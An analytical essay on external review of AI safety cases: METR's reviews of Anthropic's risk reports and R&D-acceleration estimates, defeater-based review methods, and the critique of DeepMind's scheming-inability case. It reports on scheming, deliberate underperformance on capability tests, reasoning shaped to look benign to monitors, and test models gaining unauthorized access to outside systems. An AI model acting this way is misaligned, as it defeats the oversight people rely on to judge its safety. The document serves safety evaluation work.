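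The public wording also left out part of the question, because the threshold covers a speed-up the company expects as well as one it has observed. Even a confident "not yet" would not have settled whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But the warning is less useful if the public learns of it sixteen weeks later. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review in Mowshowitz's newsletter, had already said of the July 15 date that a month's delay now seemed like quite a while.

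### The evidence behind METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with researchers. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

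This estimate cannot show that Anthropic's August statement was false, because it covers newer models and compares recent progress with a particular period rather than with what would have happened without AI. METR judged that AI probably accounted for most of the increase by October, but it was very unsure of that too.

The published evidence leaves wide uncertainty about how much faster benchmark scores are rising. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

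Staff opinions were again a poor guide. In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and much of a company's progress depends on choosing the right experiments. Even if the employees' estimates were right, the company's overall progress could have sped up much less.

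METR based its conclusion on more than the benchmarks, but readers cannot see much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and Brinsa quotes its admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

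Readers of this assessment, like readers of a system card, therefore have to take some of the support for its conclusion on trust. They have more reason to trust it than readers of a system card do, because METR did not develop the models and disclosed how much was missing. But readers who treat "about twice as fast" as an established measurement are still more confident than the published evidence justifies.

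News coverage can remove the remaining uncertainty. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, says Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omits the limit to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3. The public sentence in Anthropic's August report had the same fault in the other direction. Both presented a rough estimate near two as a plain statement, so readers couldn't see how close the call was.

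### How Anthropic replied

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying its safety policy, agreed with much of what METR concluded. According to Brinsa, he wrote that AI was making the company's research faster, though he could not say precisely by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is a reasonable concern, and publishing methods for speeding up AI development would also be dangerous, even if the purpose was to show that development is speeding up.

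But it does not explain the wording of the August report. Anthropic could have written "roughly two" without revealing anything about its methods. The private estimate contained a number, a direction of likely error and an admission that the true figure might be higher, but the public version included only the least worrying part. Nothing in METR's published conclusions suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Summaries often omit qualifications, and readers cannot tell from the summary whether that has happened.

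The company then changed its public position, writing in an early November securities filing, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read the METR assessment and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### What Anthropic corrected

Anthropic had accepted many of METR's earlier criticisms before either published anything. In 2025, METR's draft review contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version contained 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, a few of them new. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 the following spring, METR dropped 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions so that readers could see the original objections and those that remained.

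One of the 2025 revisions corrected a factual claim the argument depended on. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about the model's written reasoning. Safety researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and it is less informative if training has rewarded the model for making it look good. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in another model's system card.

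Someone at Anthropic had given an answer that seemed right, and no one had needed to check it until an outsider asked how they knew. There is no sign that anyone lied. METR's other checks were limited. It had interviewed only one employee about the company's answers by the time it finished the review, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between its models.

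METR expected smaller corrections to the February risk report. It wrote one review of the report as it stood, and another that assumed Anthropic would disclose the missing survey answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the survey question. METR recommends the first review to readers. The changes would make the description of the survey accurate but would not make the survey better evidence, and METR judged the evidence inadequate in both reviews.

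Preparing material for a reviewer can expose mistakes before the reviewer sees it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR in August, the company discovered a set of records its search had missed. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity.

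The fourth incident also shows why a lack of reported incidents can be misleading. When METR wrote in March that weeks of public use had passed without a major incident, the January event had already happened, but nobody had noticed it. That event does not undermine METR's conclusions about public use or automated research, because it occurred in a test and had nothing to do with automating research. But finding no incidents is more reassuring the more thorough the search was, and Anthropic's first search had missed one.

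### Disclosure and criticism

METR could make most of its criticisms only because Anthropic had disclosed the material for them. Anthropic published the first answers to its staff survey in the Opus 4.6 system card, so METR could show that "0 of 16" was incomplete. Anthropic also gave METR the survey questions, told it about the participant who had not answered, and let it read the private estimate of the speed-up. METR published its findings even though Anthropic had the right to redact them and, in the reviews from March to October, to veto them.

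Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing METR to investigate its research, though he would have preferred fewer redactions. By his account, METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the private evidence considerably changed the views of at least some well-informed readers.

If Anthropic had published only its conclusion that the risk was very low, METR could not have objected to the survey's lowest answer, the follow-ups or the missing reply. A customer or regulator who ranks companies by the number of faults reviewers found in their reports would therefore place Anthropic below a company that had shown its evidence to nobody.

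## How can a reviewer argue against a safety case?

METR found the weak points in Anthropic's reports by questioning one step of the argument at a time. Safety engineers have turned this kind of criticism into a procedure. The reviewer writes down each specific reason to doubt the safety case (a "defeater"), attaches it to the part of the argument it threatens, and records whether anyone has answered it. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published the results of using this procedure on a safety case from Google DeepMind. They found serious gaps, but had already noticed many of them on a first reading.

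### Three kinds of doubt

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the evidence is accurate.

Take the invented safety case about biological weapons, in which volunteer biologists wrote twelve production plans with a model's help and none would have worked. A reviewer might raise three doubts:

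- Rebutting: someone with basic training has already made a dangerous agent by following the model's instructions.
- Undermining: the graders marked some working plans as failures.
- Undercutting: the volunteers had to write a whole plan in advance, while a real attacker could go back to the model after every failed attempt.

Authors use these words differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and Bloomfield and Rushby count inadequate evidence as undercutting. The distinction is still useful because each type usually needs a different response. If the first doubt is correct, the developer has to change the model or withdraw the claim. The second doubt requires regrading, and the third requires a different trial or a reason why repeated help would make no difference.

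### Making doubts part of the case

An ordinary safety case collects support for the claim that a system is safe. In eliminative argumentation, the author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, lists the reasons why it might be, and tries to refute them. Someone can doubt each refutation too, so the process repeats. Confidence is meant to grow as doubts disappear.

Assurance 2.0 keeps the ordinary structure but requires a documented search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to hazard analysis, in which engineers search for ways a system could cause harm and log what they find. To make doubts easier to spot, they want every step of a finished argument to be deductive if possible, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Suppose a team argues that its testing was sound because it used a sound procedure, judged the results correctly and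 tested the right software. This follows only if nothing else could have gone wrong, so the team has to add and support that claim too, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

Their main example is a system, such as a safety device in a nuclear plant, that must respond correctly whenever it is needed. An analyst claims that the device is reliable because it passed a certain number of random tests. But if failures are ignored, almost any device will eventually pass that many. A device that fails one time in ten will reach its hundredth pass after about 111 attempts, but its chance of passing 100 in a row is only about 1 in 38,000. The analyst therefore has to show that the device passed the tests in a row and never failed any others. A reviewer might also doubt whether the testers could recognize a failure, and that doubt needs its own argument and evidence.

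Barrett and colleagues explain that while a doubt, or defeater, is open, the claim it affects is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. The case's authors must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept what remains as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend keeping answered defeaters in the file, normally hidden, so later evaluators can see whether somebody has already considered their doubts.

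### Giving someone the opposite job

Barrett and colleagues want other people to have the explicit goal of finding faults in a safety case, to counter the authors' bias towards their own conclusion. They compare the authors to a defence lawyer and the critics to a prosecutor, whose opposite biases should roughly cancel out. The authors would first hold sessions to criticize their own case. They could use checklists, imagine that the case had failed and ask why, or get suggestions from a language model, which *CoDefeater* (2024) tried on two cases. Experts elsewhere in the company would then criticize the case, followed by outsiders, and the authors would revise it after each round.

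Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use the same comparison in *Safety Cases*, recommending that companies and regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial.'" Here, a risk case is a second document containing the opposing argument, whereas Haddon-Cave used the term for an improved safety case.

Outside challenge has some practical support. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review attributed this partly to the evaluators having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

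But a reviewer's bias against a safety case cancels the developer's bias toward it only if the two are about equally strong and both sides have the means to argue their position. A prosecutor can call witnesses and demand documents, but an outside reviewer of a published safety case may have only what the developer chose to publish, and much less time to review the case than the developer had to write it.

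In Assurance 2.0, the fullest form of opposition is a counter-case, a complete argument that the safety claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a different team, which might raise doubts the first team would never have considered. The second team's task is easier in one respect, because one strong defeater is enough to defeat the claim, while the first team has to deal with every defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a team working without reference to the original case might produce irrelevant objections. A team can avoid this by starting from the original case, attacking each of its claims and reopening each doubt it answered.

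### The DeepMind safety case

DeepMind's safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company concerned scheming, which means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests designed to measure them.

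*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the reviewers tested this argument. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the team worked from published documents.

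After studying the method, the reviewers read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Together, they then examined its scope and logic, wrote their own description of the system, and considered how it might cause harm. Smaller groups weighed the evidence and checked the underlying theory, and the team finished by writing counter-cases. Following Leveson's advice, they aimed to show that the system was not safe to use.

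### Missing definitions

Much of the reviewers' difficulty was with the main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind never defined "severe harm" in the paper. It had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe, but the reviewers thought it still had to state what its own safety case covered. To continue, they defined a single incident as severe if it causes losses of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

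The case also didn't describe the system it was supposed to cover. The claim might have been about the model alone, or about the model with its memory, software tools, access rights and human supervisors. The reviewers' own description had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. "Internal deployment" could also have meant either use within Google DeepMind or use across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

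These gaps affect whether the tests are relevant. A model with little information about its surroundings might get what it lacks from its instructions, stored memory or documents that other software retrieves for it. A test of the model alone could therefore be accurate and still understate what the whole system can do.

The main claim was also broader than the argument. DeepMind argued only about harm through scheming, but the claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. DeepMind worded the paper's summary more cautiously, calling the models "almost certainly incapable" where the main claim had "could not". A reader who remembered only the main claim would have drawn a stronger conclusion than DeepMind had argued for.

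The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it as a deployment decision, which explains some of their complaints, such as that it lacked the engineering records an aircraft maker would supply. That standard is harsh if the case was only research. But the reviewers also called it more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and they could find many of its gaps only because DeepMind had set out its reasoning.

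### A premise that rested on an analogy

One premise of the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind used it to conclude that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. In the diagram of the safety case, DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither. The closest thing was a short paragraph stating that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers considered this an analogy, and said DeepMind also needed to show that AI systems would be watched as closely as employees and were similar enough to them.

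They then looked for counter-examples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. In both, the staff had access to an important system, and the usual checks failed.

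The CrowdStrike failure clearly contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, while its argument was about deliberate sabotage. But a misaligned AI could submit a similarly faulty update and would only have to make it look like an ordinary mistake. That takes some stealth, though probably much less than the most skilled human saboteur has.

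DeepMind also overstated its support for the other half of the theory, that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. The company called this "expert consensus" and cited two works. The reviewers found support in them for the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but not for any particular minimum. One of the two also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong without any situational awareness, which DeepMind did not mention.

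Two of the reviewers went through the logic of the whole argument, taking one branch each and then criticizing each other's work. They mainly objected to DeepMind's assumption that a model is safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. A model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, and a stealthy model without situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions. They recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

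### Weighing the tests

The reviewers also asked whether DeepMind's test results were more likely if its claims were true than if they were false, a question based on the idea behind Assurance 2.0's confirmation measures.

| Claim about the tests or the model | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
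| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimated that the suite amounted to about three distinct tests. A model might also fail all eleven because it is bad at using tools, so a reader who counted the failures separately would overestimate the evidence.

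The two people who did this work found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles. But they concluded that "the outputs were not directly useful" and recommended the exercise only if a team has time.

One appendix to the review treats two of the five stealth tests as largely uninformative, while another counts the same two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 percent of the time. Reviewers must judge whether that shows stealth, persuasiveness or hurried users, and labelling the evidence "weak" or "moderate" does not settle the question.

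### The counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they give six arguments that DeepMind's tests cannot show that the abilities are absent, including that the tests are narrow and that the model may have deliberately done badly. In the second, they challenge the reliance on human oversight, since AI systems can act faster than people and produce more output than anyone can check. In the third, they argue that testing a model is not enough without assurance about the organization running it, including who controls changes to the model, who checks the testing software, and who can overrule commercial pressure.

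None of these is a counter-case in Bloomfield and Rushby's original sense, because the reviewers don't argue that the model would cause severe harm, only that DeepMind had not shown that it wouldn't. This is a reasonable aim for people with no access to the model, but a decision-maker should not mistake a successful objection of this kind for evidence that the model is dangerous.

Some of the objections would apply to almost any current AI model. According to the first counter-case, safety-critical systems typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate through behavioural tests alone. If the requirement is one failure per billion hours, as for some aircraft systems, testers would need about three billion hours (more than 340,000 years) without a failure to be 95 percent confident of meeting it. DeepMind's evidence falls far short of this standard,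 but the objection applies equally to safe and dangerous models, so it can't help a reviewer tell them apart.

### What the method added to a first reading

When the six reviewers combined their doubts from a first reading of the case, they already had many of the points they later developed, according to an appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They also saw at once that the case was incomplete. How much each reviewer noticed depended on their experience with AI, AI testing and safety engineering.

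The later stages seem to have added mainly detail and evidence. A reader might suspect from the start that the oversight premise was weak, but someone had to search the paper to find that it lacked threat modelling, read the cited sources and find counter-examples. Someone also had to compare the eleven tests to discover that nine were nearly the same. A developer would find that count harder to dismiss than a general complaint about narrow tests.

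The structured method also left things out. When the team returned to its first notes at the end, it found four significant points that the next six weeks of structured work had not developed:

- The case dealt with whether the model could scheme, not how likely it was to try.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.
- A model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
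- DeepMind called its case an inability argument, but relied on human oversight, which is a way of controlling a capable model.

These details are important. The last one affects what evidence DeepMind needed, since a control argument requires tests of the oversight itself. Reviewers who use a structured method should therefore keep their first impressions and recheck them before they finish.

The comparison can't show how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The reviewers had studied the method the week before their first reading, so it may have influenced even their initial doubts, and no second team reviewed the case without it. Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's two creators, helped design the review. The team's conclusion that the method works well is plausible, but it would be more convincing if it came from comparing two equally experienced groups that had the same amount of time, with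 only one using the method.

### A card for every doubt

A doubt is of little use to later reviewers if it is recorded only as a short label on a diagram. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a form for recording each doubt, modelled partly on model cards. They drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things to record, grouped under what, why, who, when, where and how. These include the claim being challenged, the reason for the doubt, the expertise of the people who raised it, the conditions in which it applies, and any remedy, with its limits and the risk that remains.

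They found that some published defeaters were too vague to help, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." The form requires the author to explain how something might fail and how much that would matter. It also records the team's reasons for dismissing a doubt, which a new member might otherwise have no way to check.

But a reviewer who only checks that every heading on a card is filled in can miss problems in the content. One of the paper's examples concerns a drone that combines radar, camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, for instance because of radar clutter, the drone can switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, without explaining why a delay under two seconds would break it. The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun,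 which would do nothing about radar clutter.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a drone and a molecular device, and left user studies for later. Their examples show that people can fill in the cards for very different systems. It is still unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more faults or judge their severity more accurately.

### Numbers and rankings

An executive cannot tell from a long list of doubts how confident to be. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for the small fragment of a cyber safety case in which each of seven components needed 99.3 percent confidence. The fragment's claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The seven days consist of one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down.

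In an example with invented confidence levels of 60 to 90 percent for the components, multiplying the levels gives 17 percent confidence in the whole case, assuming the components are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total 150 percent, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. The two methods give nearly the same result when every component is very strong, but in this example the result depends heavily on which one the assessor picks.

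The confidence required in each part of the argument rises quickly with the stakes. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability that an AI system causes a catastrophe while in use. If any fault in the seven-part argument would lead to a catastrophe, a reviewer would need about 99.986 percent confidence in each part. This exaggerates the requirement, since most faults would not lead to one, but nobody can estimate to within a hundredth of a percentage point how willing an executive would be to shut down a profitable model.

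Barrett and colleagues also used a panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on the same small language model, to estimate the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyber case would prove correct. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 percent, and they changed little when the researchers repeated the exercise. The estimates are therefore reproducible, but they can all share the same error because they came from one model.

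Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, though they think trying to do so can improve a safety case. They report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems. For frontier AI, a low figure may be most useful as a reason to ask which component is responsible.

Teams also need to decide which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that might force the largest changes to the argument or the system. They rank the rest with a score:

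> priority = (probability that the doubt is correct + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and a team can give some terms more weight. In the example, one doubt is that attacks can go undetected for weeks. This doubt has a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, which gives it a score of 1.38. The other doubt, that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure, scores 0.85. The team should therefore investigate undetected attacks first.

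Adding probability and gain can rank trivial doubts above serious ones. A trivial doubt with a 0.9 probability of being correct, a gain of 0.001 and an effort of 0.1 scores about 9, far above both serious doubts, because it is likely to be correct and easy to investigate. Multiplying probability by gain before dividing by effort would put it last. With the original formula and equal weights, a team could spend weeks resolving trivial doubts and build up a long record of them.

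### When the search can stop

A reviewer can stop the review early if one doubt is fatal to the safety case and the developer can't answer it. The DeepMind reviewers said that if they had worked closely with the company, they could have rejected the case soon after starting and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing that information.

Knowing when to stop objecting and approve the case is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby use a standard from philosophy called indefeasibility, which requires everyone to have dealt with all the doubts they know of and to be sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The standard allows some uncertainty if the people responsible have examined and consciously accepted it.

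The weakness of this standard is that it depends on what reviewers can imagine. An inexperienced team may run out of ideas quickly and sincerely believe that no credible doubts remain. In the first readings of the DeepMind case, some people noticed more than others despite having the same document and training, which shows how much experience matters.

If reviewers work separately, they can roughly estimate how many doubts they have all missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and software engineers have used the same method for faults in code. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 serious doubts, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four probably remain. The true number will be higher if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things,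 which is likely if they have similar training. Even so, if their lists barely overlap, it is too soon to stop looking.

How much a reviewer searches should also depend on the decision. A company could reasonably leave a doubt open during a small trial that it can reverse within an hour, but it may need to resolve that doubt before it gives the same model control of its security systems.

### Can answered doubts reassure too much?

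Suppose a developer lists fifty doubts about its safety case and answers every one convincingly. Bloomfield and Rushby think confidence in the case should reflect how many doubts the developer has dealt with and how serious they were. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its level before the doubt was raised.

When a developer rules out a danger, the effect on a reviewer's confidence should depend on whether the reviewer had already allowed for that danger. Suppose a reviewer is 80 percent confident that a model is safe, and the remaining 20 percent includes five percentage points for one particular danger. If the developer conclusively rules out that danger, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 80 ÷ 95, or about 84 percent. If the reviewer had never thought of the danger, hearing about it should lower their confidence,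 and ruling it out should bring their confidence back to about 80 percent. It might end up a little lower, because the reviewer has learned that they can overlook a serious possibility.

The seriousness of the doubts matters much more than the number answered. If all fifty doubts together accounted for only half a percentage point of the reviewer's uncertainty, answering every one should raise confidence from 80 percent to 80.4 percent. A reviewer impressed by fifty resolved entries could easily raise their confidence much more.

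Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people omit, misclassify or selectively include doubts to make a safety case look robust. For example, a developer might concentrate on small problems that are easy to solve and leave out a fundamental one. The same omission can happen by accident, since people naturally think first of the objections they know how to answer.

Even unanswered doubts can reassure reviewers by making the author seem candid. The DeepMind reviewers listed 20 defeaters when they checked the argument's logic, and DeepMind had already published ten of them. It admitted, for example, that the model might do better with improved software around it, that its comparisons with humans were few and noisy, and that companies might have economic reasons to weaken oversight. It wrote that the safety case would still hold in the near future, but did not explain why these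 risks were acceptable. Publishing the doubts helped the reviewers but did not strengthen the support for the conclusion.

A reviewer can limit the influence of the developer's list of doubts by writing their own first. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that outsiders decide which parts of a case are weakest before they see the developer's assessment. The fault-tree experiment gives a good reason for this, since even mechanics underestimated how much was missing from the diagram. The reviewer can then check whether each doubt on their list appears in the developer's record. A serious doubt that is missing deserves more attention than further answers to the doubts the developer did record.

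## Can outside reviewers and AI reviewers supply the challenge?

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had no access to the model and no say in whether the company used it. A developer's own staff can have both, but they would be criticizing their employer. Outside evaluators who can see a company's private evidence fall between these two groups. METR's work with Anthropic is a well-documented example, and its terms have changed several times since 2025. Developers and evaluators have also begun to use AI models for some of the reviewing.

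### The company's own critics

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team criticized the test findings on Opus 4.6 before executives decided on the release. A team like this can object in time to change the decision, and it doesn't have to negotiate for access to every document.

Outsiders learn little from an internal review team if its criticism stays inside the company. In 2025, Anthropic's team wrote its own review of the company's pilot sabotage report, and Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft. METR could therefore compare its own doubts with those of the internal critics. METR also received an internal review of the February 2026 report.

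Internal critics cannot be independent, however honest they are, because they depend on their employer for their salaries. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the business they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Whistleblowing rules give staff another way to object. METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had used them over the 2025 sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who thinks the company has misjudged a risk may not see that as a breach of policy and so may not report it.

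### Reviewing a report from outside

METR's 2025 review began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report with and without its proposed redactions. Anthropic let the team question its staff in a shared chat channel and speak to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind its assessment. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous research abilities. Another was that METR knew of every unusual tool or method that could make the model substantially more capable. METR wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately, but METR completed only one interview before publication. METR thought its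 practices at the time would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR also read the material Anthropic had redacted from the public report and judged the redactions. Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered data and trained models, how its models differed across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that these details were sensitive and confirmed that the public report marked every redaction. When METR pointed out that some of the hidden material was important to the argument, Anthropic added a description of what it had withheld.

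A report with no redactions can still leave out evidence, and readers might wrongly assume that they have all of it. The February 2026 report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal monitoring, private test suites and the staff survey, and gave readers only summaries of them. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of this material.

### Who controls publication

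Anthropic's rights over METR's reviews have varied.

| METR review | Main material | Anthropic's rights over publication | Redactions to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one interview | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | None |
| Automated research, April 2026 | Report, internal review, survey questions and follow-up summaries | Veto and redaction | None |
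| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | None |
| Pace of research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR has worked under restrictions at other companies too. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a standard confidentiality agreement. According to Lucas Sato, who answered readers' questions about that evaluation, METR redacted details of its checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

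For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report. Under this arrangement, a company can't rewrite the conclusion but can remove evidence that would have persuaded readers to accept it.

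### What an approval is worth

A veto does not always make a favourable review less informative. Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident that a model is safe, and an evaluator would approve 95 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones. An approval multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, which should raise the reader's confidence to 93 percent. The calculation is the same with a veto if everyone already knows that this evaluator is at work and the veto doesn't affect what it writes.

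Secret reviews are a bigger problem. Suppose the company privately hires three such evaluators, who reach their verdicts independently, and publishes one favourable review if it gets any. A dangerous model would now obtain at least one approval 66 percent of the time:

> 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

The published approval multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a reader should be 86 percent confident. A reader who doesn't know about the other two evaluators will instead be 93 percent confident.

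While METR was still reviewing the February report, Anthropic let it say so publicly. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why. This protection against suppressed reviews takes little effort, although METR still wants to replace general vetoes with rights only to redact.

Publicity can't stop an evaluator from softening a review in advance because it expects the company to object. METR wrote that Anthropic's publication checks in 2025 did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. That rules out such changes during the checks, but it is harder for anyone, including METR, to know whether METR would have written a harsher first draft for a company that could not run such checks.

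An approval is also weaker evidence if the evaluator saw only what the developer chose to write. In the same example, suppose a dangerous model's report would be convincing enough to win approval 85 percent of the time. The approval then multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the reader should be about 82 percent confident. A reader who hears that "an independent evaluator agreed" and assumes a deeper investigation might again become 93 percent confident. The extra eleven points of unwarranted confidence come from the review, not the original document.

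METR rates the argument and the conclusion separately, which should help with this, but only for people who read past the conclusion. A customer who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic about automated research could easily have become more confident in the February report, even though METR had found its evidence inadequate.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much more access for its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models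 itself and was not given the chance.

Anthropic refused to continue with at least one planned check before METR had reached any conclusion. The check examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Readers can't tell what it would have found, but because METR disclosed that the check was dropped, they at least know not to take the missing result as reassurance.

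METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies measure use of their models), which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

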